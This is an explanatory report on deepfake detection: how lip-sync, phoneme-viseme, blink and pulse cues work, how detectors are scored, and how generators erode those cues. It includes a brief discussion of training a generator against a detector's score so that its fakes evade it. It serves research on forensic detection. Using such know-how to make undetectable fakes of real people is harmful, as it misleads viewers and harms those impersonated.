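# Deepfake detection when generators are trained on the detectors' own cues

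## How deepfakes and deepfake detectors work, and how detection is scored

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image made or altered with AI so that a person or event appears real. Cropping and colour correction do not count. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues reserve the term for media plausible enough to leave a false impression of who did what, when or where. The generator is the AI model that makes or alters the media. A detector is a program that scores how likely media is to be fake, using cues, which are measurable differences between real and fake media.

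Many cues for detecting fake videos of people talking depend on whether the lips move in time with the words and whether the voice suits the face. Generator developers also want these to match, since badly timed lips spoil a dubbed lecture, for example. Since at least 2020, researchers have therefore trained generators on lip-timing scores, some of which come from the same networks that detectors use. This training weakens the lip-timing cue, often without anyone having considered detectors.

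### Four kinds of fake

*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) sorts video deepfakes into three groups: those that change the person's identity (face swaps), those that change the movement of the face (lip-sync deepfakes and portrait animation), and those that change the whole picture (joint audio-video generation).

A face swap puts one person's face onto another person in an existing video and keeps the original expression, pose, gaze, lighting and background. Swapping no longer takes long. The system in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) swaps faces at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. Because the swap preserves the original mouth movements, the lips may still match the original soundtrack, so checking lip timing may reveal little.

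A lip-sync deepfake takes a real video of a person and redraws the mouth region to fit other speech, leaving everything above the mouth as real footage. Wav2Lip, which Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, works frame by frame. It receives the current face, a copy of that face with the lower half masked, and a short stretch of the new speech, and it returns the same face with a new mouth. The margin for error is small because viewers can notice a mismatch lasting only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

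Portrait animation needs no video of the victim. It animates one still image of a face to match a speech recording or another person's filmed expressions. Older surveys, such as *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024), call the video-driven version reenactment or "puppet-master". *VibeAvatar* (Wang, Li and Tang, 2026) presents a speech-driven system of the same name that predicts a path of facial motion from the audio and warps the photograph along it. The system makes ten seconds of video in under ten seconds, using about 3 GB of graphics memory.

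Joint audio-video generation produces picture and sound together in one model, usually from a written prompt. Previously, people generated silent video and added sound afterwards. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a single process that works on compressed audio and compressed video at once, and *Découpage* (2026) lists Seedance 2.0 among the other closed systems of this kind. OpenAI's Sora 2 was another, but OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the end of the Sora app and September 24 as the end of developer access. In its developer guide *Video generation in the Gemini API*, Google now recommends a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, as the default. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), this model can also edit existing video to change what people say, an ability that Google is restricting for now.

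*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that detectors depend on traces of alteration, such as a mismatch between a changed channel and an untouched one, and that fabricated recordings lack these traces. Joint models, however, have mismatches of their own. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-Generation*, gave four open joint models vague prompts, such as a person playing "a musical instrument", and used separate classifiers to identify the instrument in the picture and the one in the sound. With the vaguest prompts, which also covered animals and speakers, the picture and sound from most of the models matched barely more often than those in randomly paired clips. The test checked whether the picture showed the source of the sound, so it does not show that lips are out of time with speech. It also did not include Veo 3 or other closed systems.

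### From a clip to a verdict

A detector gives each clip a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of fakes caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of real clips wrongly flagged.

Research papers more often report AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real item. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is a perfect ordering. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead people who have to use one. For example, a detector that scores 5% of real clips above every fake and the other 95% below every fake has an AUC of 95%. But a user who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of real clips would have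 to set the threshold above every fake, so the detector would catch none. For this reason, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports the detection rate at a fixed 1% false-positive rate.

Plain accuracy is also misleading because it depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, 79% of the items are fake, so a tool that answered "fake" every time would be 79% accurate.

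In ordinary use the mix usually runs the other way, and fakes are rare. Take a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips, and run it on 10,000 clips of which 1%, or 100, are fake. It catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 real clips, which is 495. Of 585 alarms, 90 are right: about 15%. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give the general formula, where π is the share of items that are fake:

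$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of alarms that are correct to about 48%. If fakes then become ten times rarer, at one in a thousand, the share drops to 8.3%, as a table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows for a defence with the same error rates. The AUC would not change, because it does not depend on how common fakes are. The problem also affects real detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that if 1% of images were fake, 57% of the alarms from one tested image detector would be correct, and 13% of those from another.

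An alarm from a system that scans everything is therefore little more than a reason to look closer. The same detector is more useful where fakes are common. *Evaluating Deception* suggests confining checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, partly because that can raise the share of fakes among the cases checked.

All of this assumes that the false-positive rate is known, and it may not be. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) ran image detectors on real smartphone photos, setting each threshold where the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on a reference set. When the reference fakes came from an older generator, several detectors flagged at most 11% of the real photos, and one of them, UnivFD, flagged as few as 0.2%. When the reference fakes were modern, those detectors all flagged between 17% and 91% of the same photos, and UnivFD flagged 39.1%. A false-positive rate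 depends on the threshold and test set as much as on the detector, so a figure quoted without them is close to meaningless.

Detection rates can mislead because a detector does best on fakes that resemble its training data. Sometimes it has learned a shortcut, an accidental feature of the dataset (such as how the files were saved) that separates real from fake without being a sign of forgery. Held-out testing addresses this by using test material from a source the detector never trained on. The scores depend on what the testers hold out. In results compiled by Jia and colleagues, an image detector called SAFE reached 88.4% accuracy on generators new to it but only 58.6% on new kinds of subject matter. Holding out individual clips while keeping the same generators and subjects is a much easier test than either.

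### How developers train a generator

Most current video generators learn by removing noise. Developers compress a real clip into a smaller set of numbers, add random noise, and have the network predict how to recover the clean clip. The loss is the difference between the prediction and the correct answer, and training reduces it by adjusting the network a little at a time. The trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new clip.

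A pixel-by-pixel loss averages error over the whole frame, so it can give little weight to the small details that viewers care about most. Wav2Lip's predecessors trained on this kind of loss between the generated face and the real one, and Prajwal and colleagues calculated that the lips accounted for less than 4% of it. Luo and colleagues found the same problem in face swapping. Across their test pairs, a face-similarity score changed by more than 0.75 while the average error that the loss penalises changed by less than 0.05, so the loss could penalise a slight blur as much as the wrong person's face.

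So developers add terms to the loss that measure the neglected detail directly. Wav2Lip's full loss is

$$L = 0.90\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.03\,L_{\text{sync}} + 0.07\,L_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The reconstruction term is the pixel difference. The sync term comes from a modified SyncNet, a network that scores how well mouth movement and speech line up in time. It learned this from real video and was then frozen, so it did not change while the generator trained. Luo and colleagues similarly use a frozen face-recognition network to penalise the generator when the swapped face does not match the intended person.

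The remaining term in Wav2Lip's loss comes from a discriminator, a second network that trains alongside the generator and learns to tell its output from real images. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, which the generator then learns to remove. Prajwal and colleagues added a discriminator because the sync term improved lip shapes but sometimes left the mouth blurry. A discriminator is in effect a narrow detector that trains against the output of one generator and keeps changing until training ends.

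A reward, by contrast, is a score that a model learns to raise through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. VibeAvatar first learns to animate faces in the ordinary way. In a second stage, it generates a group of candidate videos from the same photograph and speech, and models of human preference score each one for aesthetic appeal, visual quality and motion quality. Training then makes the candidates that score well relative to their group more likely and the others less likely. Wang and colleagues apply this only to the early steps of generation, which determine head movement and general expressiveness, and not to the later steps, which form the fine lip detail.

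Reinforcement learning can use any program that returns a score as its reward, including a deepfake detector, even if developers can't see how the program works. Using SyncNet as a loss, by contrast, requires access to its inner workings, because developers have to trace how each small change in the picture would change the score.

### Three ways a cue can disappear

Sometimes generators simply get better. Gazis and colleagues note that newer ones leave fewer visible traces, and generating video and audio together may likewise reduce errors in lip timing. According to *Vorch-Human* (2026), models that learn video and audio together match the two much more closely than methods that add the audio afterwards. The open joint models that Jung and colleagues studied have noise removal as their base training objective, so some of that match can arise without anyone scoring lip timing. Veo 3's ability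 to make deepfakes is an example of such a by-product. When Google tested the model for dangerous capabilities, the only one "of note" was that it could turn images into "quite good" deepfakes, though these were worse than those from dedicated tools and harder to control, particularly in speech.

A cue can also wear away because the measurement behind it becomes a training goal, as lip timing did in Wav2Lip. Prajwal and colleagues wanted to translate lectures and films, and they used a sync score because it was the best available measure of the problem they were trying to fix. The face-recognition loss in face swapping is similar, because a detector that compared a face with known pictures of the person would rely on much the same measurement. Both general improvement and these training goals would wear cues away even if nobody intended to evade detection.

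Third, a developer can use a detector's output as the training reward, so the generator learns to produce whatever the detector scores as real. This trains the generator to fool the detector, even if the developer only wants realism. Gazis and colleagues warn that attackers could tune their fakes to evade known forensic cues.

These routes should affect detection cues differently. General improvement probably weakens many cues at once, but unevenly. A training goal aimed at one cue may leave untouched whatever its measurement misses. A lip-timing score, for example, does nothing directly about skin texture or the sound of the voice. A detector reward trains the generator to weaken whatever that detector relies on. If that is a shortcut, the fakes might escape one detector while remaining obvious to others. A generator's success on the score it was trained to raise is therefore weak evidence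 that its clips are hard to detect. Stronger evidence comes from a held-out detector, one that played no part in the generator's training.

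## How detectors measure the match between speech and face

Sound and picture in a television broadcast can drift apart by several hundred milliseconds. Chung and Zisserman designed SyncNet, the network behind the sync term in Wav2Lip's loss, to measure that drift from the picture and sound alone (*Out of time*, 2016). Later researchers applied the same idea to deepfakes. They convert the video of the mouth and the speech into lists of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are.

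### SyncNet step by step

The network works on a fifth of a second at a time. One input is five consecutive greyscale images of the mouth, from video at 25 frames a second. The other is the 0.2 seconds of sound that go with them, laid out as a grid of 13 frequency measurements at 20 moments. Each input passes through its own encoder, a network that condenses it into a vector, here a list of 256 numbers. The score is the straight-line distance between the mouth vector $v$ and the sound vector $a$:

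$$d = \lVert v - a \rVert$$

A small distance should mean that the mouth and the sound fit together. Untrained encoders give meaningless distances, so Chung and Zisserman trained theirs on about 600 hours of BBC news programmes. A genuine pair was five mouth images with their own sound. To make a false pair, they kept the images and shifted the sound by up to two seconds within the same clip. For $N$ pairs, the loss was

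$$E = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,y_n d_n^2 + (1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\right]$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a genuine pair and 0 for a false one. For genuine pairs the loss grows with the distance, so training pulls their vectors together. For false pairs the loss is above zero only while the vectors are closer than a chosen margin $m$, so training pushes them apart to that distance and no further.

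Both kinds of pair have the same speaker, microphone and room, so the encoders can't tell them apart by learning which voice belongs to which face and have to learn timing instead. The pairs don't need manual labels because most broadcast speech is already roughly in sync. Some, such as dubbed speech, is not, so Chung and Zisserman trained the network once, used it to remove supposedly genuine pairs with large distances, and trained it again on the rest.

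To measure a whole clip, SyncNet compares each group of five frames with the sound at every offset within one second either way. It then averages the distances over the clip, separately for each offset. In a real recording the averages are high at most offsets and drop sharply at one, which is the clip's timing error. The depth of the drop is the sync confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \text{median distance over all offsets} - \text{smallest distance}$$

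Suppose the average distance is about 13 at most offsets and 6 at the best one. The confidence is then 7, similar to the scores of around 6 to 7 for the well-matched clips that Chung and Zisserman plotted. If the sound came from an unrelated recording, no offset would stand out, so the smallest distance might be 12 and the confidence 1.

Averaging over the clip matters because the speaker may be silent during any single 0.2-second sample. In 81% of cases, one sample gave an offset close enough that viewers noticed no error. Averaging raised this to more than 99%.

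The confidence does not depend on which offset gives the best match. If a faulty upload delays the sound of a real interview by half a second, the interview still has high confidence, because its speech and mouth movements match once the sound is shifted back. This is an advantage for detecting fakes, since constant delays are common in genuine video.

A SyncNet distance is also not a probability, so a confidence of 5 has no fixed meaning. In *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet* (2024), Park, Yun and colleagues trained a successor whose output can be read as a probability. The new model reached 96.5% accuracy on LRS2, a standard collection of real talking-face clips.

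### A small example

Many detectors measure similarity instead of distance, so a higher value means a closer match. A common choice is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. *End-to-End Lip Synchronisation Based on Pattern Classification* (2020) arranges the similarities between every piece of video and every piece of sound in a matrix. The two small matrices below use invented numbers, and each row is a video frame and each column an audio frame.

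$$\text{Real clip: }\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{0.9}&0.3&0.1&0.2\\0.2&\mathbf{0.8}&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.2&\mathbf{0.9}&0.3\\0.3&0.1&0.2&\mathbf{0.8}\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Fake: }\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{0.4}&0.3&0.5&0.2\\0.3&\mathbf{0.2}&0.4&0.3\\0.5&0.3&\mathbf{0.3}&0.2\\0.2&0.4&0.3&\mathbf{0.5}\end{pmatrix}$$

The main diagonal, in bold, compares each video frame with the sound from the same moment. In the real clip it averages 0.85. The diagonal just above it pairs each frame with the sound one frame later and averages 0.3. The one just below averages 0.2. So the match is strong at one offset and weak at its neighbours. In the badly synced fake, the main diagonal averages 0.35 and both neighbours average 0.3, so no offset is much better than any other.

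If the real clip's sound arrived one frame late, its high values would move one step to the right. A detector that tries several offsets and keeps the best match would still find an average of around 0.85.

However, a single average can hide a short edit. If a forger replaces half a second of speech in a ten-second real clip, lowering the similarity there from 0.85 to 0.35, the average for the whole clip falls only to 0.825. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) therefore also plots the diagonal frame by frame, and an edit like this would appear as a dip in the plot.

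### Closed lips and lip-read words

Some detectors check for specific errors that a person could confirm by eye. For example, speakers normally close their lips to say M, B or P. The sound is called a phoneme, and the mouth shape that goes with it is called a viseme. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) transcribed each clip, located every M, B and P, and looked for a closed mouth in six frames around the start of the sound.

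In real videos, the lips closed in 99.7% of 1,582 cases. The rate was 76.8% in fakes from Audio-to-Video, a system that fits the mouth to a new recording. In fakes from Text-to-Video, which changes a speaker's words to match typed text, it was 70.2% for short edits and 18.7% for longer ones. In four fakes from Instagram and YouTube, the rate was 45.5% before the researchers corrected a constant shift between sound and picture and 90.9% afterward, so a delay alone can cause this kind of check to flag a video as fake.

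The check also needs a reasonably long clip. Real speakers produced about 0.7 of these sounds a second, so a three-second clip contains around two. Using 30-second clips and a person to judge whether each mouth was open, Agarwal and colleagues caught nearly all the fakes from the three research sets and misclassified 4% of the real videos. When a network trained only on Barack Obama's mouth judged this instead, accuracy on the short Text-to-Video edits, which show other people, fell from 97.4% to 81.0%.

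Comparing whole sentences uses more of the speech. In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) transcribed each video twice, once from the audio and once by automated lip-reading of the silent video. The two transcripts disagreed significantly more in lip-sync deepfakes than in authentic videos. *DiMoDif* (2024) measures the disagreement by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other and dividing by their combined length, so that 0% means identical and 100% means completely different. Real videos had a lower average than fake ones on all three benchmarks it examined.

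This approach depends on the lip-reader, and even a good one makes many mistakes on real video. *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction* (Shi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced AV-HuBERT, a network with a word error rate of 26.9% when reading lips and 1.3% when transcribing sound. Some lip-reading errors are hard to avoid because words such as "pat" and "bat" look the same on the lips, and only context distinguishes them. A few mismatched words are therefore normal in a genuine recording. One advantage of the method is that an investigator can read both transcripts and see where they differ.

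### The benchmark behind most of the scores

Most of the results below come from FakeAVCeleb, a dataset by Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021). It starts from 500 real YouTube clips of celebrities speaking English, one per person, averaging 7.8 seconds. Khalid and colleagues made 19,500 fakes from these clips: 500 with a real picture and a cloned voice, 9,000 with an altered picture and the real voice, and 10,000 with both altered.

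FakeAVCeleb was made with four tools, all now old. Faceswap (2017) and FSGAN (2019) exchange faces, SV2TTS (2018) clones voices, and Wav2Lip (2020) redraws the mouth. Some of the videos combine tools, for instance by swapping a face with FSGAN and then running Wav2Lip so that the lips follow a cloned voice. A high score on FakeAVCeleb therefore mainly shows how well a detector catches fakes made with these tools. This report discusses newer generators later.

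### Detectors trained only on real video

Several groups have trained detectors only on real video to avoid depending on the particular fakes in a training set. They treat any video that fits poorly with what the detector learned as suspect.

*Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023) describes AVAD, a detector that tracks how the delay between sound and picture changes over a clip. A constant delay alone doesn't show that a clip is fake, because genuine videos are often a few frames out of sync from start to finish. For each video frame, a synchronisation network estimates the probability of every possible delay up to 15 frames either way, giving 31 probabilities per frame. A second network, trained on two-second clips of real video, predicts each frame's probabilities from those of the frames before it. This network can easily predict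 a steady delay, but it gives a low probability to one that jumps around in a way that real video rarely does, and AVAD flags the clip.

On FakeAVCeleb, AVAD averaged an AUC of 94.5% across four categories of fakes with altered video. On real video with a cloned voice, it scored only 71.6%, or 80.5% when Feng and colleagues trained it on a different collection of real clips. All four altered-video categories included Wav2Lip, alone or on top of a face swap, so the 94.5% average is weak evidence of how well AVAD handles other ways of altering a face.

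AV-HuBERT gave researchers a different source of vectors. Shi and colleagues trained it on 1,759 hours of real talking faces, without transcripts. They first sorted short moments of sound into numbered clusters by similarity. They then hid some of the sound, replaced parts of the lip footage with footage from elsewhere in the same video, and trained the network to predict the cluster numbers for the hidden and replaced parts. They trained for five rounds, rebuilding the clusters from the network's own features after each one. In some of the training they removed the sound or the picture completely, so the network learned to predict the same clusters from lips alone, sound alone or both. This makes its vectors for lips and for sound comparable.

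AV-HuBERT also uses context from the whole sequence, while SyncNet uses only a fifth of a second. *Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* (2024) found that AV-HuBERT's similarity scores were steadier than SyncNet's on real video, and used them to train a generator.

*SpeechForensics* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses AV-HuBERT as a detector with almost no additions. It feeds the model the lips without sound, then the sound without lips, and computes the cosine similarity between the two outputs frame by frame. As in the small example, it averages along the diagonal, tries a range of offsets and keeps the highest average. A low result indicates a fake. The clips need to be fairly long, as accuracy kept rising up to about 16 seconds. The method has trouble with silence, loud background music and forgeries that don't alter the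 mouth.

To see how much the longer context mattered, Liang and colleagues also built a version limited to five frames, the same span SyncNet uses. They tested both versions and AVAD on FakeAVCeleb, leaving out the clips in which only the voice was fake, and on KoDF, a Korean deepfake dataset. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Detector | Faceswap | FSGAN | Wav2Lip | All FakeAVCeleb fakes tested | KoDF |
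|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | 52.8 | 53.9 | 93.9 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| SpeechForensics, five frames | 69.3 | 85.4 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 48.3 |
| SpeechForensics, full context | 93.9 | 96.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 91.7 |

AVAD performed close to chance on face swaps made without Wav2Lip, which fits the fact that a swap keeps the original mouth movements and their timing. The full version of SpeechForensics still caught most of these swaps, so swapping must disturb the lips in ways that a check of timing alone would miss.

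The five-frame version's AUC of 0.1% in the table, far below the 50% of guessing, means that the detector ranked almost every fake as better synced than almost every real recording. Prajwal and colleagues had trained Wav2Lip to score well with a SyncNet that also used five-frame windows, and over that span its fakes scored higher than real speech. Someone who knew that a suspect clip came from Wav2Lip could reverse the score and get a near-perfect detector, but the reversed score would do worse than chance on face swaps.

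The 99.0% shows only that in 2020 a generator tuned to match lips to speech over a fifth of a second still made errors over longer stretches. AV-HuBERT's lip-reading supports this, since it produced sentences close to the spoken ones on real clips but often produced nonsense on fakes.

*Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues, 2024) also uses AV-HuBERT features, but adds a small network trained on real videos to bring the lip and sound vectors closer together. The resulting detector, AVH-Align, is still used for comparison. *BabelFake*, a multilingual benchmark from October 2026, tests both it and SpeechForensics.

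### Detectors trained on labelled fakes

Other detectors learn from real video first and from labelled fakes afterwards. *AVFF* (Oorloff, Koppisetti and colleagues, 2024) cuts 3.2-second real clips into eight time slices, hides the sound in half of them and the picture in the other half, and trains a network to predict what is hidden in each channel from the other. A classifier then receives the features of the actual sound and picture, along with the features predicted for each channel from the other, and learns from labelled examples which combinations are fake. Like *DiMoDif*, *AVFF* compares sound and picture, but it uses no preset definition of a mismatch.

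Oorloff and colleagues trained this classifier on 70% of FakeAVCeleb and tested it on the rest. It reached 98.6% accuracy and 99.1% AUC, compared with 83.7% and 89.2% for AVoiD-DF, the best earlier audio-visual detector.

If the test portion had the same mix as the whole of FakeAVCeleb, which is 97.5% fake, a detector could reach 97.5% accuracy by calling every clip fake. The AUC is better evidence that the detector separates real from fake, though it doesn't show which cue the detector used. RealForensics, which ignores the sound when it judges a clip, came second with an AUC of 94.6%, so many of these fakes can evidently be detected from the picture alone.

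Oorloff and colleagues also held out one category of fake at a time and trained on the rest. The average AUC for fakes with altered pictures was 99.5%. But they used the same categories as Feng and colleagues, and all four included Wav2Lip, so it stayed in the training data whichever category they removed. The AUC was lower on other datasets, at 95.5% on part of KoDF and 86.2% on part of DFDC, a large collection released by Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and academic researchers.

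*Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024) presents LipFD, a detector that places video frames next to a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. It checks for conflicts between the two, such as strong high-frequency sound while the lips are still. It also compares crops of the head, the face and the lips, because speech moves the whole head slightly and a generator that redraws only the mouth may not reproduce that movement.

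Liu and colleagues built their own dataset, AVLips, with the generators MakeItTalk and Wav2Lip, both from 2020, and SadTalker and TalkLip, both from 2023. They trained LipFD on Wav2Lip fakes, and it reached 95.27% accuracy on that generator. Accuracy was slightly higher on MakeItTalk, at 96.93%, but fell to 79.33% on TalkLip, though neither was used in training. TalkLip's developers had concentrated on making the mouth form the right words, which is much of what LipFD examines.

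Training on labels also lets a classifier learn shortcuts. For instance, Smeu and colleagues found that fakes in two widely used datasets began with a brief silence. Using AV-HuBERT features doesn't alone remove this risk. *AV-Lip-Sync+* (2023) trains a classifier on those features with FakeAVCeleb's labels, so the classifier can still learn any other pattern that correlates with the labels.

### The assumption they share

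These methods all assume that a fake's picture matches its sound less well than a real recording's does. *Detecting Deepfakes Without Seeing Any* (2023), which compared AV-HuBERT features before SpeechForensics did, describes matching picture and sound as very hard for the generators of the day and adds, "we expect them to achieve only partial results." The classifiers in AVFF and LipFD can also use other signs of forgery, but their designs start from the same assumption.

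The assumption that speech and face match better in real recordings than in fakes can fail for both. Dubbing, video-call lag, people talking over each other and a hand in front of the mouth all weaken the match in genuine video and lead to false alarms. Oorloff and colleagues list several of these among AVFF's limitations. Fakes with well-matched lips lead to misses, and by 2020 Wav2Lip's fakes already matched better than real video when measured over a fifth of a second. SpeechForensics detected those fakes by measuring over a longer stretch of speech, which works as long as generators match sound less well over that stretch than real people do.

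## Earlier cues and how they were lost: blinking, pulse and frequency traces

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built detectors on three other details that generators got wrong: blinking, the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in the skin, and the balance of coarse and fine detail in an image. None of these cues lasted. Developers can remove a cue by targeting it specifically, as happened with lip timing, or it can disappear as generators improve overall. A fake can also retain the detail from the real video it alters, without anyone having tried to reproduce it. How a cue was lost matters when choosing a detector today, because a pulse retained this way has to come from a real video, so a fake made from a written prompt may not have one.

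### Missing blinks

Adults blink about 17 times a minute at rest and 26 in conversation, and each blink lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) estimated that a photo taken at random would catch a blink about 7.5% of the time, and people rarely post photos with closed eyes. DeepFake, a face-swapping program that became public in early 2018, learned faces from posted photos, so it had few examples of closed eyes.

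Li, Chang and Lyu trained a network to judge whether an eye was open or closed in each frame, using earlier frames as well because a small eye is hard to judge from a single frame. They then collected 49 interview and presentation clips, averaging ten seconds, and used DeepFake to make a face swap from each. In the conference version of the paper, they counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes, so the swap had removed about nine blinks in ten.

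Every fake fell below ten blinks a minute, which Li and colleagues took as a normal average. They did not report how many of the originals also fell below it, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Their AUC of 99% measures how well the network told closed eyes from open ones, an easier task than telling fake videos from real ones. In a 2018 article for general readers, Lyu gave a detection rate of over 95%. Ten blinks a minute is fewer than two in a ten-second clip, and they noted in the preprint that people blink less while reading, as many politicians probably do on camera. A genuine video of someone reading a speech could therefore fail the check.

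Li and colleagues called blinking "a relatively easy cue" and expected forgers to add it. Lyu wrote in his article that they could do so by including photos with closed eyes in the training data or by training on video.

It is less clear when this happened. The best first-hand evidence is from June 2019, when Lyu wrote in TIME's *'Deepfakes' Are Videos Designed to Trick You Into Thinking They're Real* (2019) that the latest generation of deepfakes "has adapted", but gave no date for the change. Schneier (2018), in *Detecting Fake Videos*, quoted a press account in which Lyu's team received anonymous emails a few weeks after posting the draft, with links to YouTube fakes that blinked more normally. The emails are evidence that such fakes existed by then, but not that anyone had changed a generator in response to the paper. Some systems could already produce blinks in June 2018, when Gizmodo's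 *Most Deepfake Videos Have One Glaring Flaw* described Deep Video Portraits, which copied an actor's blinks and gaze onto another person's face. By March 2022, even a crude fake of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy calling for surrender included blinking, according to Communications of the ACM's *Outsmarting Deepfake Video*.

Blinking seems to have returned by all three routes. Fakes that follow a filmed actor can inherit the actor's blinks, and generators trained on video can learn to blink because their training data includes closed eyes. A voice recording contains little information about when the speaker blinked, so developers of speech-driven animation added blinks on purpose. *EmoFace* (2024) and *MoDiT* (2025) both describe systems with added blinks, and the stated aim in each is realism. The *EmoFace* system, which animates 3D faces, originally produced no blinks, so its developers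 added a control that closes and reopens the eyes over 13 frames, or about 0.2 seconds, at a rate the user can adjust. The *MoDiT* talking-head generator has a separate blink module, and removing it made the blinks much less realistic.

The University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) described mismatched blinking as a problem that generators had since fixed, so normal blinking is no longer a reason to trust a video. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) still lists missing, excessive and asymmetrical blinks as signs of a fake, citing earlier work, and some of these finer faults may well persist. For example, in *MoDiT*'s own comparison, its generator produced a fuller blink than the older SadTalker, so a detector that measured how far the eyelids close might still catch some SadTalker fakes.

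### The heartbeat in the skin

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so the colour of the face changes slightly with every heartbeat. Viewers don't notice the change, but a camera records it, and software can recover the pulse by tracking the average skin colour from frame to frame. This is called remote photoplethysmography. Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019), in *FakeCatcher*, reasoned that a generator could make each frame look right and still fail to keep these colour changes consistent across the face and over time.

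Their detector, FakeCatcher, maps the middle of the face onto a rectangle and divides it into 32 patches. It tracks the colour of each patch for 128 frames, about four seconds, and arranges the 32 signals and their frequency content as a single image. A small network then classifies that image as real or fake. Accuracy was 96% on Face Forensics, an early dataset made with one generator, and 91.07% on 142 videos that Ciftci and colleagues gathered from the web. On Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity face swaps, accuracy was 91.50%. The detector caught 99.41% of the fakes in that set but wrongly flagged 23.6% of the real videos.

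One of their experiments also casts doubt on whether the pulse was what gave the fakes away. Given a real video and its fake counterpart, the program had to pick the real one by how well the signals from different parts of the face agreed. Ciftci and colleagues repeated this with only part of the frequency range at a time:

| Frequencies used | Equivalent in beats per minute | Pairs sorted correctly |
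|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 3.04 Hz | 63 to 182 | 88.51% |
| Above 4.68 Hz | above 281 | 94.92% |
| Full range | | 95.15% |

These fast changes separated the pairs better than changes in the heart-rate range did. Since no human heart beats 281 times a minute, some of the signal must have come from something other than a pulse, perhaps flicker that the generator added between frames. Ciftci and colleagues had deliberately kept variation that a heart-rate monitor would filter out as noise. FakeCatcher's high scores were therefore not good evidence that fakes lacked a pulse, and it might still detect a fake that had one.

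Seibold, Eisert and colleagues (2025), in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, tested the pulse cue directly. They filmed twelve people in a studio and recorded some of their heartbeats with contact sensors. They swapped faces between the videos, making 858 fakes with networks trained for particular pairs of people and 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool for live face swapping. To measure the pulse, they lined up the face from frame to frame and averaged its colour changes over ten-second windows. They also subtracted any rhythm that appeared in the background, because camera or compression noise can look like a pulse. One recording had a background rhythm of about 150 beats a minute, which carried over into every fake made from it.

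In the real videos, the measured heart rate differed from the sensor reading by an average of 1.80 beats a minute. In the fakes, it differed from the source person's reading by an average of 1.85 beats for the pair-trained networks and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. The heart rates in the fakes also followed those in the source videos over time, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the pair-trained networks and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. So the pulse in such a fake comes from the person who was originally filmed, not the person whose face appears. The generators had no component for modelling a heartbeat, but they redraw each frame from the matching source frame, and some of the colour change evidently survives.

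The pulse is therefore a clear case of inheritance. Seibold and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, but it may have begun earlier. They also found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a 2021 dataset, but they could not match those fakes to their source videos and had no sensor readings to check the heart rates against. For fakes from the older FaceForensics++ dataset, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Seibold and colleagues point out that much of the research reporting no pulse had used low-quality video, where the signal is hard to measure even in real people. Some early fakes may therefore have carried a pulse that nobody could detect reliably.

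Developers could also add a pulse deliberately. Ciftci and colleagues proposed a generator called "BioGAN", with an extra discriminator that would penalise implausible biological signals, and acknowledged that it would put an "expiration date" on their detector. The obstacle was that their signal processing was hard to turn into a loss function. Seibold and colleagues cite other researchers who have since inserted or altered pulse signals in face videos, but the fakes in their own tests showed a pulse without this step.

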